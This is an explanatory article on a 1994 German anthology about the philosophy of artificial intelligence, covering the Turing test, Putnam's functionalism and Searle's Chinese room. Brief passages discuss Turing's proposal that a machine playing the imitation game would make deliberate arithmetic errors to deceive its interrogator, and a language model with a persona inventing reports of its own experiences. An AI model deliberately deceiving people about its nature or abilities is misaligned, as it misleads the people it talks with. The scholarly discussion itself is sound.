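# Walther Ch. Zimmerli and Stefan Wolf's Reclam anthology "Künstliche Intelligenz: Philosophische Probleme" (1994)

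## The anthology, its editors and its introduction

*Künstliche Intelligenz: Philosophische Probleme* ("Artificial Intelligence: Philosophical Problems") is a small, cheap German-language collection of essays that Walther Ch. Zimmerli and Stefan Wolf edited for the Stuttgart publisher Reclam in 1994. It belongs to a debate, then a little over forty years old, about whether a machine can think and whether the human mind is itself something like a computer program running on the brain. Philosophers took up these questions soon after engineers had built the first electronic computers. By the early 1990s psychologists, linguists, brain researchers and computer scientists were arguing about them too, often in English.

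### The book and its editors

Zimmerli and Wolf's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (1994) has 278 pages and is number 8922 in the Universal-Bibliothek, Reclam's series of small, inexpensive paperbacks, according to the catalogue of the Technisches Museum in Vienna. The Japanese union catalogue gives the same figures, adds a height of 15 centimetres and lists copies in three Japanese libraries. Only the bookseller Schweitzer differs, giving the year as 1993 and the length as 276 pages. That page count cannot be right if the bibliography ends on page 278, as the library records state. The Japanese catalogue also gives 1994 as the copyright year, so 1994 is the date to cite.

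Reclam reprinted the anthology in 2002. The theological bibliography Index Theologicus lists the reprint, Zimmerli (2002), *Künstliche Intelligenz*, with the same ISBN, length and bibliography pages as the 1994 printing, so a page reference to one should work for the other. The entry also gives a price of DM 12.00 (about €6.14 at the official rate). This is almost certainly the 1994 price, because Germany introduced euro cash at the start of 2002 and the entry still has a national bibliography number from 1994.

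Reclam began the Universal-Bibliothek in Leipzig in 1867 with Goethe's *Faust*, and generations of German pupils have read their set texts in it. The series includes plays, novels and philosophy, in plain volumes that fit in a jacket pocket. The format has hardly changed. Reclam's second edition of Alan Turing's 1950 essay on thinking machines, *Computing machinery and intelligence* (2023), in English and German, is also 15 centimetres tall. The anthology's place in the series suggests that the publisher had students and general readers in mind, but doesn't show that teachers used it.

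Zimmerli, a Swiss philosopher born in 1945, had been publishing on the computer since at least 1988. His seven-page *Künstliche Intelligenz: die Herausforderung der Philosophie durch den Computer* (1988), whose subtitle means "the challenge to philosophy from the computer", appeared in the first volume of a journal for interdisciplinary research. Zimmerli (1989) is a sixteen-page piece with the same title in another periodical, *Themen aus der Wissenschaft*. It may be an expansion of the first piece or the same text in a different layout, and the bibliographic data are not enough to tell which. He also contributed to Friedrich Rapp's 1990 volume *Technik und Philosophie* ("Technology and Philosophy"), which is listed in the bibliography of Eraßme's Aachen doctoral thesis, *Der Mensch und die „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2002).

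The title of the two articles presents the computer as a challenge to philosophy. A subtitle is not enough to establish a whole position, but other German teachers of philosophy felt a similar challenge. One of them, Reinhard Golecki, taught at a Hamburg grammar school and described it in *Können Computer denken?* (1994) ("Can Computers Think?"), his guide to AI for teachers of philosophy and computing. He recalls the stories that Gotthard Günther, a Hegelian philosopher who had emigrated to the United States, told about working with American cyberneticists. When Günther spoke of reflection and self-consciousness, they would ask whether he could build that. He would say of course not, and they would reply that he had not really understood what he was talking about, but that if he could tell them exactly what he meant, they would build it for him. By this standard, a philosophical account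 of the mind fails unless somebody can turn it into a working design. A philosopher can reject the standard, since we understand many things we cannot build, but must then give another account of what it means to understand a mind.

The library records say very little about Stefan Wolf beyond giving his name on the title page and under the introduction. Even his name is sometimes missing. The cataloguers of the 2002 reprint put three dots after "Zimmerli", and the University of Bamberg's entry for the introduction lists Zimmerli alone as editor of the book. Bamberg's entry for the whole volume lists both men as editors, as do the Vienna and Tokyo catalogues.

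### What the volume contains

According to the catalogues, Zimmerli and Wolf's introduction ("Einleitung") takes up pages 5 to 37 and the bibliography pages 271 to 278, which leaves at most 233 pages for the essays. The record in RelBib, a bibliography for the study of religion, classes the book as a collection of essays and links to a separate table of contents, but none of the catalogue records lists any of the essays or their authors.

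The catalogue entries do not confirm that the anthology includes Turing, Hilary Putnam or John Searle, all of whom a reader who knows the field would expect to find. Putnam, an American philosopher, compared mental states to the states of a computing machine, and Searle argued that running a program is not enough for thought. Müller's *Bibliographie der Schriften von Hilary Putnam* (1993) shows that Putnam's "Minds and Machines" (1960) had been available in German since 1977, in a translation by Andreas Kemmerling. The editors could therefore have reprinted it, but this does not show that they did.

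The British philosopher Margaret Boden published a comparable English anthology, *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, with Oxford University Press in 1990. The references in Eraßme's thesis show that it included Turing's 1950 essay, a 1976 paper by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon on symbols and search, Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), and a paper by Aaron Sloman on motives and emotions. Boden's selection shows which papers an editor of the period could treat as standard, but it does not establish what the German anthology contains.

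For the same reason, one cannot yet say what Zimmerli and Wolf left out, or whether they included German authors or anything on the ethics of AI. Librarians classed the reprint under the philosophy of science, "philosophical cybernetics", technology and morals, and, oddly, software for cooperative work. These class marks record where a library would shelve the book, so the heading on morals does not prove that there is a chapter on morals.

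The introduction would answer most of these questions. At 33 pages, it makes up about an eighth of the volume, which is long for a foreword but about right for a survey of the field. The Bamberg entry has no abstract, so the evidence covers only the introduction's authorship and length. It doesn't show which problems the editors counted as philosophical, how they ordered the essays or whether they took a side. Zimmerli's earlier titles can't settle these points, because he wrote the introduction with Wolf.

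### Artificial intelligence around 1990

To most people working on it in 1994, "artificial intelligence" meant programs that handle symbols by rule. The name goes back to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Eraßme finds that research since then has aimed both to build intelligent systems and to learn from building them what intelligence is, including in humans. The second aim drew in philosophers. Golecki, writing in 1994, had come to doubt that AI was one field. He quotes the researchers Daniel Bobrow and Patrick Hayes on the complaint that calling AI a single discipline is like lumping together car engineering, classical dynamics and biomechanics because all involve movement.

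The philosopher Christian Nimtz (2012) defines symbol processing as converting strings of signs into other strings by rules that depend only on the signs' syntactic properties (their form and arrangement). The signs can have meanings, but these play no part in the processing.

For example, a garage's diagnostic program might store the string NOISE-IN-NEUTRAL, which a mechanic has typed in, and the string IF NOISE-IN-NEUTRAL THEN WORN-BEARING. Its one general rule is to write down Y whenever it has both a string X and a string IF X THEN Y. The program compares NOISE-IN-NEUTRAL letter by letter with the text between IF and THEN, finds a match, and writes WORN-BEARING. It would go through the same steps if every expression were replaced with a nonsense syllable. The mechanic reads the output as a statement about a gearbox, but the procedure does not depend on that meaning.

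Several hundred such rules, drawn from interviews with specialists, make up an expert system, the main commercial product of AI in the 1980s. Golecki wrote drily that the public heard promises of thinking computers in the press while the engineers were developing electronic checklists for diagnosing gearbox damage.

The ambition behind the checklists was much larger, though. In the early 1980s Golecki heard a lecture at the University of Hamburg that compared people with programs at understanding language and pictures, playing chess, proving theorems and applying expert knowledge. The speaker concluded that people were still ahead in most areas, but he saw no limit in principle to what programs could do. Golecki asked whether that also held for judgement and practical reason, the abilities he had learned from Kant to value most. The speaker admitted that he had never thought about it, then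 reasoned that if people do not decide such things completely arbitrarily, they must be following conscious or unconscious rules, which researchers could find and program.

That reply contains the central assumption of the symbolic approach and also its weakest point. Behaviour can be orderly without any rule being represented in whatever produces it. A planet's path, for example, fits an equation that is not represented in the planet. Getting from "people do not judge at random" to "people follow rules that we could write down" requires a further argument, which the speaker did not give.

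The rival approach did without written rules. Its supporters, the connectionists, built neural networks: many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another. In the simplest case a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and switches on if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ,

where θ is a threshold. With both weights at 0.6 and the threshold at 1, the unit switches on only when both inputs are on, because 0.6 falls short and 1.2 does not. Lower the threshold to 0.5 and either input is enough. The unit has changed from "and" to "or", and nobody has written a rule containing either word.

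Nobody needs to pick the numbers by hand, either. One can show the unit an example, compare its output y with the correct answer t, and change each weight by η(t − y)xᵢ, where η is a small step size. The threshold shifts similarly, but in the opposite direction. Nothing changes if the answer was right, but if the unit stayed off when it should have been on, the weights of the active inputs go up a little. After enough examples, the unit gets every case right, provided suitable weights exist.

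No single unit can compute "one or the other but not both". The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so its threshold θ must be above zero. It must come on for either input alone, so each weight must be at least θ. But then the two weights add up to at least 2θ, so the unit also comes on when both inputs are 1, when it should stay off. Adding a layer of units between input and output solves the problem, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical method for training such layers. That made networks a serious competitor by the time Zimmerli and Wolf were working on the anthology, and today's language models descend from those networks.

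Looking back in 2002, Eraßme treats symbolism and connectionism as two of four basic views of AI, alongside a biological view and one that appeals to quantum physics. He criticizes all four from the standpoint of a moderate realism that draws heavily on Thomas Aquinas. The fourfold division is his own, but the split between symbols and networks was widely recognized. That split was less deep than it appears in the polemics, since researchers mostly ran their networks as programs on ordinary computers. The two sides disagreed about whether to describe thinking as steps that one could write out in sentences or as a pattern of numerical weights that no sentence expresses.

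### The mind-computer analogy

Golecki called the "computer model of the mind" the real and contested core of the question of whether computers can think. In the usual form of the mind-computer analogy, the mind is to the brain roughly what a program is to the machine that runs it.

The comparison is persuasive because the same program can run on very different machines. A program that sorts names alphabetically can run on a home computer and on a mainframe that have almost no components in common. Both machines carry out the same series of steps, which can be described without mentioning the circuits. Functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, applies this idea to the mind. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is typically caused by injury and in turn causes wincing, distress and the wish for it to stop. Each pain is a physical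 event, but pains need not all be the same kind of physical event, so a creature with very different insides, or a machine, could also have pains.

The garage program shows a second attraction. If the two strings it starts from are true, the string it writes is also true, although the machine responds only to the strings' shapes. Logicians had found how to design formal rules that never lead from truth to falsehood. This was progress in explaining how matter can reason, because it showed how a series of physical causes can correspond to good inferences. It left open where the symbols get their meanings.

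Writers disagreed about how literally to take the analogy. Eraßme quotes the American philosopher John Haugeland, who thought the real question was whether we are ourselves computers, in a suitably abstract sense. Golecki was warier, noting that the clock and the steam engine had once been symbols of whole epochs, and that the computer was now turning from a product of human thought into a model for it. That history is a good reason for caution, but it hardly refutes the analogy. Unlike a clock, which does one thing, a computer can carry out any procedure that somebody manages to spell out, and this generality made the comparison with the mind more than a fashion.

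Much of the disagreement is about the level at which to look for thought. Golecki built a teaching unit around the choice among currents of electrons and molecules, the material a system is made of, its functional architecture, and its inputs and outputs. Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person from written answers alone, tests only the outputs. Functionalists look for thought in the functional architecture. Searle held that the material matters, because a brain has causal powers that a program lacks.

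## The case that a machine could think

Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) and Putnam's "Minds and Machines" (1960) are the standard texts on this side of the debate. Zimmerli and Wolf may well have reprinted both, but the catalogue entries list no chapters. Turing looks for thought in a machine's written replies to questions, while Putnam looks for it in how the machine's inner states relate to one another.

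### The imitation game

In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing opens with the question "Can machines think?" and drops it within a paragraph. Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage fixed those definitions, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he calls absurd. He therefore replaces the question with a game.

A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who types questions to them and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, although the man can claim to be truthful too. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The machine is therefore compared with a man trying to pass for a woman. Later in the paper, Turing has a man play B without commenting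 on the change, and the machine has to pass for a human being. This is the version most people mean by "the Turing test". Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, traces a more restricted form of the test to the last paragraphs of Turing's earlier report "Intelligent Machinery".

The answers in Turing's game are typed so that looks and voice don't affect the result. Turing recognizes that the game might still be unfair to the machine, which could do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He grants that this objection is strong, but replies that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. Passing would therefore still be some evidence of thinking, even though failing would prove little.

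Turing allows only digital computers in the game, and argues that this excludes less than it seems to. His example is a wheel that clicks round through three positions, with a lever that stops it and a lamp that lights in one position. A short table gives the wheel's next position for each combination of wheel and lever positions. A computer that stores the table can predict everything the wheel will do, and it can do the same for any machine with a finite number of distinct states. One computer with enough storage and speed can therefore imitate any of these machines, given the right program.

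Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of 10⁹ would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. He counts storage in binary digits, so 10⁹ is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity he gives for the Manchester computer of his day. Home computers had that much by 2000, but nobody had written a program that played that well. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, though he called both beliefs conjectures.

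### A wrong sum

In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

The correct answer is 105721. From the right, the first three digits are 1 (7 + 4 = 11), 2 (5 + 6 + 1 = 12) and 7 (9 + 7 + 1 = 17), with a 1 carried each time. The witness has 6 instead of 7 as the third digit, an easy mistake for a person to make, since forgetting the carried 1 gives 9 + 7 = 16.

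Turing never says whether a person or a machine is answering, and he doesn't mention the error in the sum. But some pages later in *Computing machinery and intelligence* he considers the objection that a machine's "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic would give it away. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. The error in the sum looks like one of these.

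The wrong sum, 105621 instead of 105721, already appears in the first printing of *Computing machinery and intelligence*, in the journal *Mind* for October 1950. Only three of the 54 ways to get exactly one digit of 105721 wrong amount to a forgotten carry, and this is one of them, so a random printer's error is unlikely. An accidental slip by Turing is harder to rule out, but the logician Robin Gandy's recollection in Copeland's edition counts against it. Gandy remembered Turing reading passages aloud to him, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle. Correcting the sum would spoil the example, and Reclam's bilingual edition of the paper keeps 105621 in both languages.

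Readers easily miss the mistake. Golecki found that very few of his Hamburg pupils noticed it, and that they cared little about the objection behind it because they thought of a computer's accuracy as a strength. He had to spell out for them the further question of whether a machine would make such mistakes only as a trick, or whether any machine clever enough to learn from experience would sometimes make genuine ones. Turing answers that it would, because a machine in perfect working order can still generalise from past cases and get the next one wrong. He distinguishes such false conclusions from faults in the machinery.

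### Turing's replies to his critics

In a 1949 lecture, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson refused to grant that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answers that by this standard the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. He says we avoid this result by the polite convention that everyone thinks.

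Turing adds that examiners already play this game when they question a candidate aloud to find out whether he understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. He imagines an examiner asking a machine whether its sonnet, which opens by comparing someone to "a summer's day", could just as well say "a spring day". The machine replies that this wouldn't scan, that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and that Christmas is no counterexample because the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubts that Jefferson would still call such a machine an easy contrivance.

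The reply works against anyone who demands certainty, but Jefferson's objection is stronger than Turing allows. We have evidence besides conversation that other people have minds, since their brains, bodies and life histories are broadly like ours. Someone can therefore withhold judgement about a machine without doubting other people's minds. Such a critic must then explain why the brain matters so much, which Searle, who rejects the test, later tried to do. Turing concedes that there is something mysterious about consciousness, and denies only that we must clear up the mystery before answering his question.

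In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Golecki points out that her sentence does not contain the word "only", and that it becomes an objection to AI when later writers add it. Turing reads her as reporting the evidence she had. He answers the stronger claim that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines frequently surprise him, because he has not worked out what his instructions lead to.

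Golecki tested this in class. He reminded his pupils how the sun, moon and earth line up in an eclipse, gave them a month's calendar with the phases of the moon marked, and asked whether they could name the day of an eclipse if they knew there was one that month. They had enough information, since a solar eclipse can happen only at new moon and a lunar one only at full moon, but they did not draw the conclusion automatically. The exercise rebuts the claim about surprise, but it does not settle the harder question of whether drawing out what a set of instructions already implies amounts to creating something.

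The mathematical objection is the most technical. Gödel proved, roughly, that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing prefers a related result of his own about machines. Suppose a machine M answers questions about other machines. An engineer builds a machine D that works out what M would reply to the question "Will D ever answer yes?" D then answers yes if M's reply is no, and never answers yes if M's reply is yes. M must therefore either answer the question wrongly or never answer it.

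Critics concluded that the human mind is not a machine because it sees the right answer where the machine fails. Turing replies that nobody has proved that people are free of such limits. He adds that people are often wrong themselves, and that outdoing one machine is not the same as outdoing all of them at once. Putnam gave a more precise argument in 1960. Let T be a machine that proves exactly the mathematical statements that some person can prove. Gödel's method yields a statement U, and the person can prove that if T is consistent, U is true. But T can prove that too. To assert U outright, the person would have to know that T is consistent, which they are unlikely to be able to show if T is complicated, so they lose their supposed advantage over the machine.

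### What a pass would show

The American philosopher Ned Block raised a different objection to the test in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). A test of fixed length allows only finitely many typed conversations, and Block imagines that programmers have listed all the sensible ones. Each time the interrogator types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. It answers as well as a clever person would without working anything out. Block concludes that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, and that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers as well as on what they are.

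Nobody could build this machine. Even if a conversation ran to only 1,000 characters from a keyboard of 50, there would be 50¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹, compared with some 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Only a tiny share of the strings make sense, but even those are far too many to store. This does not affect Block's argument, because he is attacking a definition, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The counterexample is less damaging if passing the test is treated as evidence of thinking. Any machine we could build would need a vastly more compact way of producing its answers, and it is reasonable to ask whether that way deserves to be called thinking.

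*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two randomised, pre-registered experiments on separate groups of people. Each interrogator held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, when instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time. They were therefore right in 27 per cent of cases, far below the 70 per cent Turing predicted as the upper limit.

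| System | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

ELIZA is a 1960s program that matches keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions. It comes within seven points of Turing's mark, so that mark is not very demanding. GPT-4.5's score of well above 50 per cent is also odd, because a model can't be more human than a person. The interrogators must have been responding to their idea of how a person chats, which the model fitted better than the real people did.

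The result does not hold under all conditions. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the model for a human. They call claims of a pass premature. They tested GPT-4, an older model, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers ran the test in Finnish, expecting the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The model met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, but with so few games, the judges' true accuracy could still be noticeably better or worse than chance.

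Golecki, writing in 1995, thought that passing the Turing test was neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. He noted that a thinking computer might find the game boring and end it with bad answers. He would still have been very impressed by a computer that kept passing in long sessions with different judges on any topic. He suspected that it would need sensors, because without them it would stumble over a question as simple as what the weather was like when it got up that morning. A language model with a persona can give an invented answer, which weakens his argument for sensors. This also illustrates Block's point well, since an invented report can read exactly like a true one.

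### Putnam's machine

Following Putnam's 1960 paper requires understanding what a machine's "state" is. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, a machine that checks whether the number of strokes in a row is even or odd starts in state A on the leftmost stroke.

| State | If the square has a stroke | If the square is blank |
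|---|---|---|
| A | move right, go to B | print 0 and stop |
| B | move right, go to A | print 1 and stop |

Given three strokes, the machine goes from A to B to A to B, reaches the blank and prints 1, for odd. The table completely describes how the machine works without specifying what A and B are made of. State A could be an open relay, the position of a cogwheel, or a coin heads up on the desk of a clerk who follows the rules by hand. Putnam calls A and B logical states, and he calls the open relay or the cogwheel's position a structural state.

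He then compares a person's thoughts and sensations to the machine's logical states, and the physical states of the body to the machine's structural states. We can follow somebody's reasoning from thought to thought without mentioning nerve cells, much as we can follow the machine from A to B without mentioning relays.

Suppose the machine also prints "I am in state A" whenever it is in state A. Under the table, being in state A directly causes it to print the words, so it doesn't have to inspect anything first. But to report that relay 36 is open, it would need a device for examining its own parts, and the device could fail. A person likewise says "I am in pain" without consulting evidence, but needs instruments to learn what the brain is doing. Richard Rorty, in *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014), credits Putnam with showing in this way how a machine could match the "privacy"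 of the mental.

The parallel is a problem for philosophers who argued that pain must be something over and above the brain because people can know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains. By the same reasoning, the machine's state A would be something over and above its relays, and nobody wants to conclude that the machine has a soul.

Putnam's 1960 claim is quite narrow. He says that the puzzles of the mind-body problem arise for any computing system that can answer questions about its own structure, so they are puzzles of logic and language and have nothing special to do with human experience. He does not say that the mind is a Turing machine, that pain is a machine state, or that any machine thinks. If the problem is supposed to be the factual one of whether people have souls, he leaves the reader a choice. Either no philosophical argument has ever thrown any light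 on it, or some argument for mechanism is correct, or some argument for dualism shows that Turing machines have souls too. Putnam gives a reason to distrust certain arguments about pain, but no reason to think that a machine feels pain. A determined opponent can still reject the parallel at the start by insisting that the machine's printed sentence reports nothing, because there is nothing that it feels like to be in state A.

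### Functionalism and Putnam's change of mind

The positive theory came seven years later. In *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates" according to Müller's bibliography, Putnam argues that pain is a functional state of the whole organism rather than a brain state. A functional state is one that plays a certain part in a table like the one above, except that the table now gives the probability of each next state. If pain were a particular physical and chemical state of the brain, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in that same state whenever they were in pain, and so would any creature on another planet that can feel pain. Putnam thinks it much likelier that their states play the same part but differ physically. This view, called functionalism, also escapes Block's objection to the Turing test, because it requires the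 right inner states to produce the answers, and a giant list of conversations doesn't have them.

In *Einleitung*, his introduction to a German selection of Putnam's essays, Müller (1993) reports that views of this kind had become the orthodoxy of the day, and that Putnam's student Jerry Fodor was among those who adopted them. By then Putnam himself had abandoned them. He gave his reasons at length in *Representation and Reality* (1988), which Suhrkamp published in German in 1991, so by 1994 both the proposal and his retraction of it were available to German readers.

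By the mid-1970s Putnam had seen one difficulty. A Turing machine is in exactly one state at a time, while a person can be in pain, jealous and thinking about lunch all at once, so pain can't simply be one state in the table. That required a better table, but the problem of meaning was more fundamental. Putnam had argued, as Müller explains, that what "gold" refers to depends not only on what a speaker knows but also on the metal itself and the experts who can test for it. Two people's brains might go through exactly the same steps, one on Earth and one on a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Their thoughts about "water" would be about different substances. If so, their program does not determine what they believe.

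Putnam also used his own octopus argument against the theory. Just as creatures with different brains can share a pain, people who reason in very different ways can share a belief, and they may have no single computational state in common. Closer To Truth's *Putnam’s Machine Functionalism* also lists embodiment and conscious experience among his reasons, but his main argument in 1988 concerned meaning. He still respected Turing. In an essay on AI from the same year, he wrote that the abstract computer would remain a great contribution to thinking about the mind even if it proved wrong, and he distinguished it from AI, which he called "something much more specific".

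One startling argument in the book is that almost any physical object runs almost any program. A rock is in a slightly different physical state at each moment. If we call its states at the first and third moments A, and those at the second and fourth B, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, just like the machine that counts strokes. If running the right program were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds. Defenders of functionalism such as David Chalmers reply that the table also specifies what the machine would have done if it had read a blank instead of a stroke, and that nothing in the rock corresponds to this. On their view, a program describes how a system's states cause one another, including in cases that never come up, and labels attached afterwards don't describe that.

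## The case that running a program is not enough for thought

Chalmers's answer to the rock helps functionalism only if the right pattern of causes is enough to make a mind. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) denied that it is enough, and his Chinese room became the best-known thought experiment on his side of the debate. He published it in 1980 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints its main articles with responses from other researchers. His article took up eight pages and the responses about twenty-five.

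German readers could already read the paper in translation, whether or not Zimmerli and Wolf reprinted it. "Geist, Gehirn, Programm" had appeared in 1986 in *Einsicht ins Ich*, the German edition of a collection by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett. Thies (1989), in *Muß der Mensch abdanken?* ("Must Man Abdicate?"), lists it as reading for an inaugural lecture in Hamburg, along with Turing's essay from the same volume.

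### Strong AI and weak AI

Searle begins *Minds, Brains, and Programs* by separating two claims. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for example because it lets psychologists state and test their hypotheses more exactly. Searle does not object to this claim. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things.

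Both terms have since changed meaning. Riebe (2008), in *John R. Searles Position zum Leib-Seele-Problem*, uses "weak AI" for systems that behave intelligently and "strong AI" for systems that really think, and many people now call any machine of human-level ability "strong AI". Searle used both terms for claims about what programming a computer achieves, so strong AI in his sense could be false even if a machine outdid every human being at every task.

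Newell and Simon proposed in 1976 that a physical symbol system, a device that processes symbols by rule, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Nimtz (2012), in *Das Chinesische Zimmer*, finds in this the claims that only symbol systems have mental states, and that a symbol system of the right complexity and organisation has them for that reason alone. He identifies the second claim, that of sufficiency, as Searle's target. Searle's argument would still hold if all human thinking turned out to involve symbol processing, provided it also involved something else.

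### Inside the room

Searle had in mind the kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories, including questions about things the stories leave out. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, because it stored a general description of what happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that the program understood the story.

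Searle imagines himself in the computer's place, locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and could not tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. A third batch comes with further rules for deciding which shapes to hand back. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script (the general knowledge about restaurants), the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the English rules the program and the shapes he hands back the answers.

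Nimtz quotes a simpler version from Searle's 1984 radio lectures. The symbols lie in baskets, and a typical rule is to take a squiggle from basket 1 and put it next to a squoggle from basket 2. In both versions the rules are so good and Searle becomes so practised that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

In the 1980 version, Searle also receives stories and questions in English. To an outsider, his answers in both languages are equally good. But he knows from the English story that a man has left a restaurant hungry, while he does not even know that the Chinese text is a story. The contrast shows what is missing without requiring a definition of understanding. Searle argues that he has everything the program could give a computer and still does not understand Chinese, so the program does not give a computer that understanding either.

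According to Nimtz, almost everybody agrees that the man in the room does not understand Chinese. The dispute is about what follows.

### From the room to the argument

In the 1984 lectures Searle set out his reasoning as premises and a conclusion. Without a further premise about brains, which this conclusion does not need, it goes as follows:

1. Syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for handling them) is all there is to a program.
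2. Minds have semantics: their thoughts mean something.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Searle argues that running a program is not enough for a mind because programs are only syntax, minds have semantics (meaning), and syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Few of his opponents doubt that minds have semantics, and his description of programs is close to the textbook one, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise. Nimtz points out that this is the only premise the Chinese room supports.

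*Die Starke KI-These* ("The Strong AI Thesis"), a German article written soon after 1990, mainly objects that Searle's proof can be made valid only by putting the interesting part into an axiom that he does not justify. This is a little unfair, since Searle offers the Chinese room as the justification. But the room contains one man following rules, while the axiom covers every possible system, so the justification is incomplete. The article also rejects the strong AI thesis as Searle and his critics had formulated it, because that formulation relies on a definition of what thinking essentially is.

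The argument also slides from programs to running programs. Chalmers shows this with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so recipes are not sufficient for cakes. A recipe on paper is not crumbly, but baking is a physical process, and so is running a program. Searle could reasonably answer that a recipe calls for flour, while a program can run on anything that goes through the right steps. So the parody is not enough to defend strong AI, but it shows that we cannot tell what a running machine can do from a fact about programs on paper.

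### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

Searle had presented the argument at several universities before publishing it, and he labels the replies by where he heard them. At Berkeley, people told him that the man is only part of a system. No single nerve cell understands English, but a whole brain does, and in the same way the man, the rule book and the baskets might together understand Chinese. Searle answers by supposing that the man memorizes all the rules and symbols and works outdoors, doing everything in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese.

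That answer assumes that a man must understand whatever a system inside him understands, which is not obvious. He has no idea how the hamburger story ends when asked in English, yet he produces a correct answer when asked in Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can say that his body houses two thinkers. Searle finds this absurd, and the defender has not shown that the second thinker exists. But Searle set out to prove that no program could ever be enough for thought, so he needs more than a sense of absurdity to rule the second thinker out.

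Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle first remarks that this abandons strong AI, because it adds causal contact with the world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he does not know this and goes on matching shapes.

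The remark is correct, but it weakens the mind-computer analogy less than it seems to. Nimtz formulates the computer theory of the mind, which Fodor did most to develop, as the view that the mind processes symbols that have content, in a system with causal ties to its surroundings. Someone who holds this theory can accept that a program alone is not enough for thought and still believe that thinking is computation.

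The German philosopher Ansgar Beckermann took this line in "Sprachverstehende Maschinen" ("Language-Understanding Machines"), a 1988 article in the journal *Erkenntnis*, reprinted in his *Aufsätze* (2012). He agrees with Searle that programs like Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which took typed commands and questions about a simulated world of toy blocks, do little more than process numbers. But he argues that a system that built up its own store of facts through perception would be different. Suppose it can tell objects that have some property F from objects that do not, and stores a symbol for "this is F" if and only if the object is F. The symbol then tracks whether the object is F, even if nobody outside the system interprets it.

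Searle had already rejected a similar proposal from Fodor. Beckermann thinks Searle is demanding that the system know explicitly that the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, and replies that implicit knowledge is enough. The system only has to be able to tell hamburgers from other things and connect the word with them alone. We judge whether a small child knows a word in much the same way. The "if and only if" condition is a problem because real perception is sometimes wrong. If the system also stores "hamburger" when it sees a fishcake in a bun, Beckermann needs a reason to say that the symbol means "hamburger" and the system is wrong, rather than that the symbol means "hamburger or fishcake" and the system is right.

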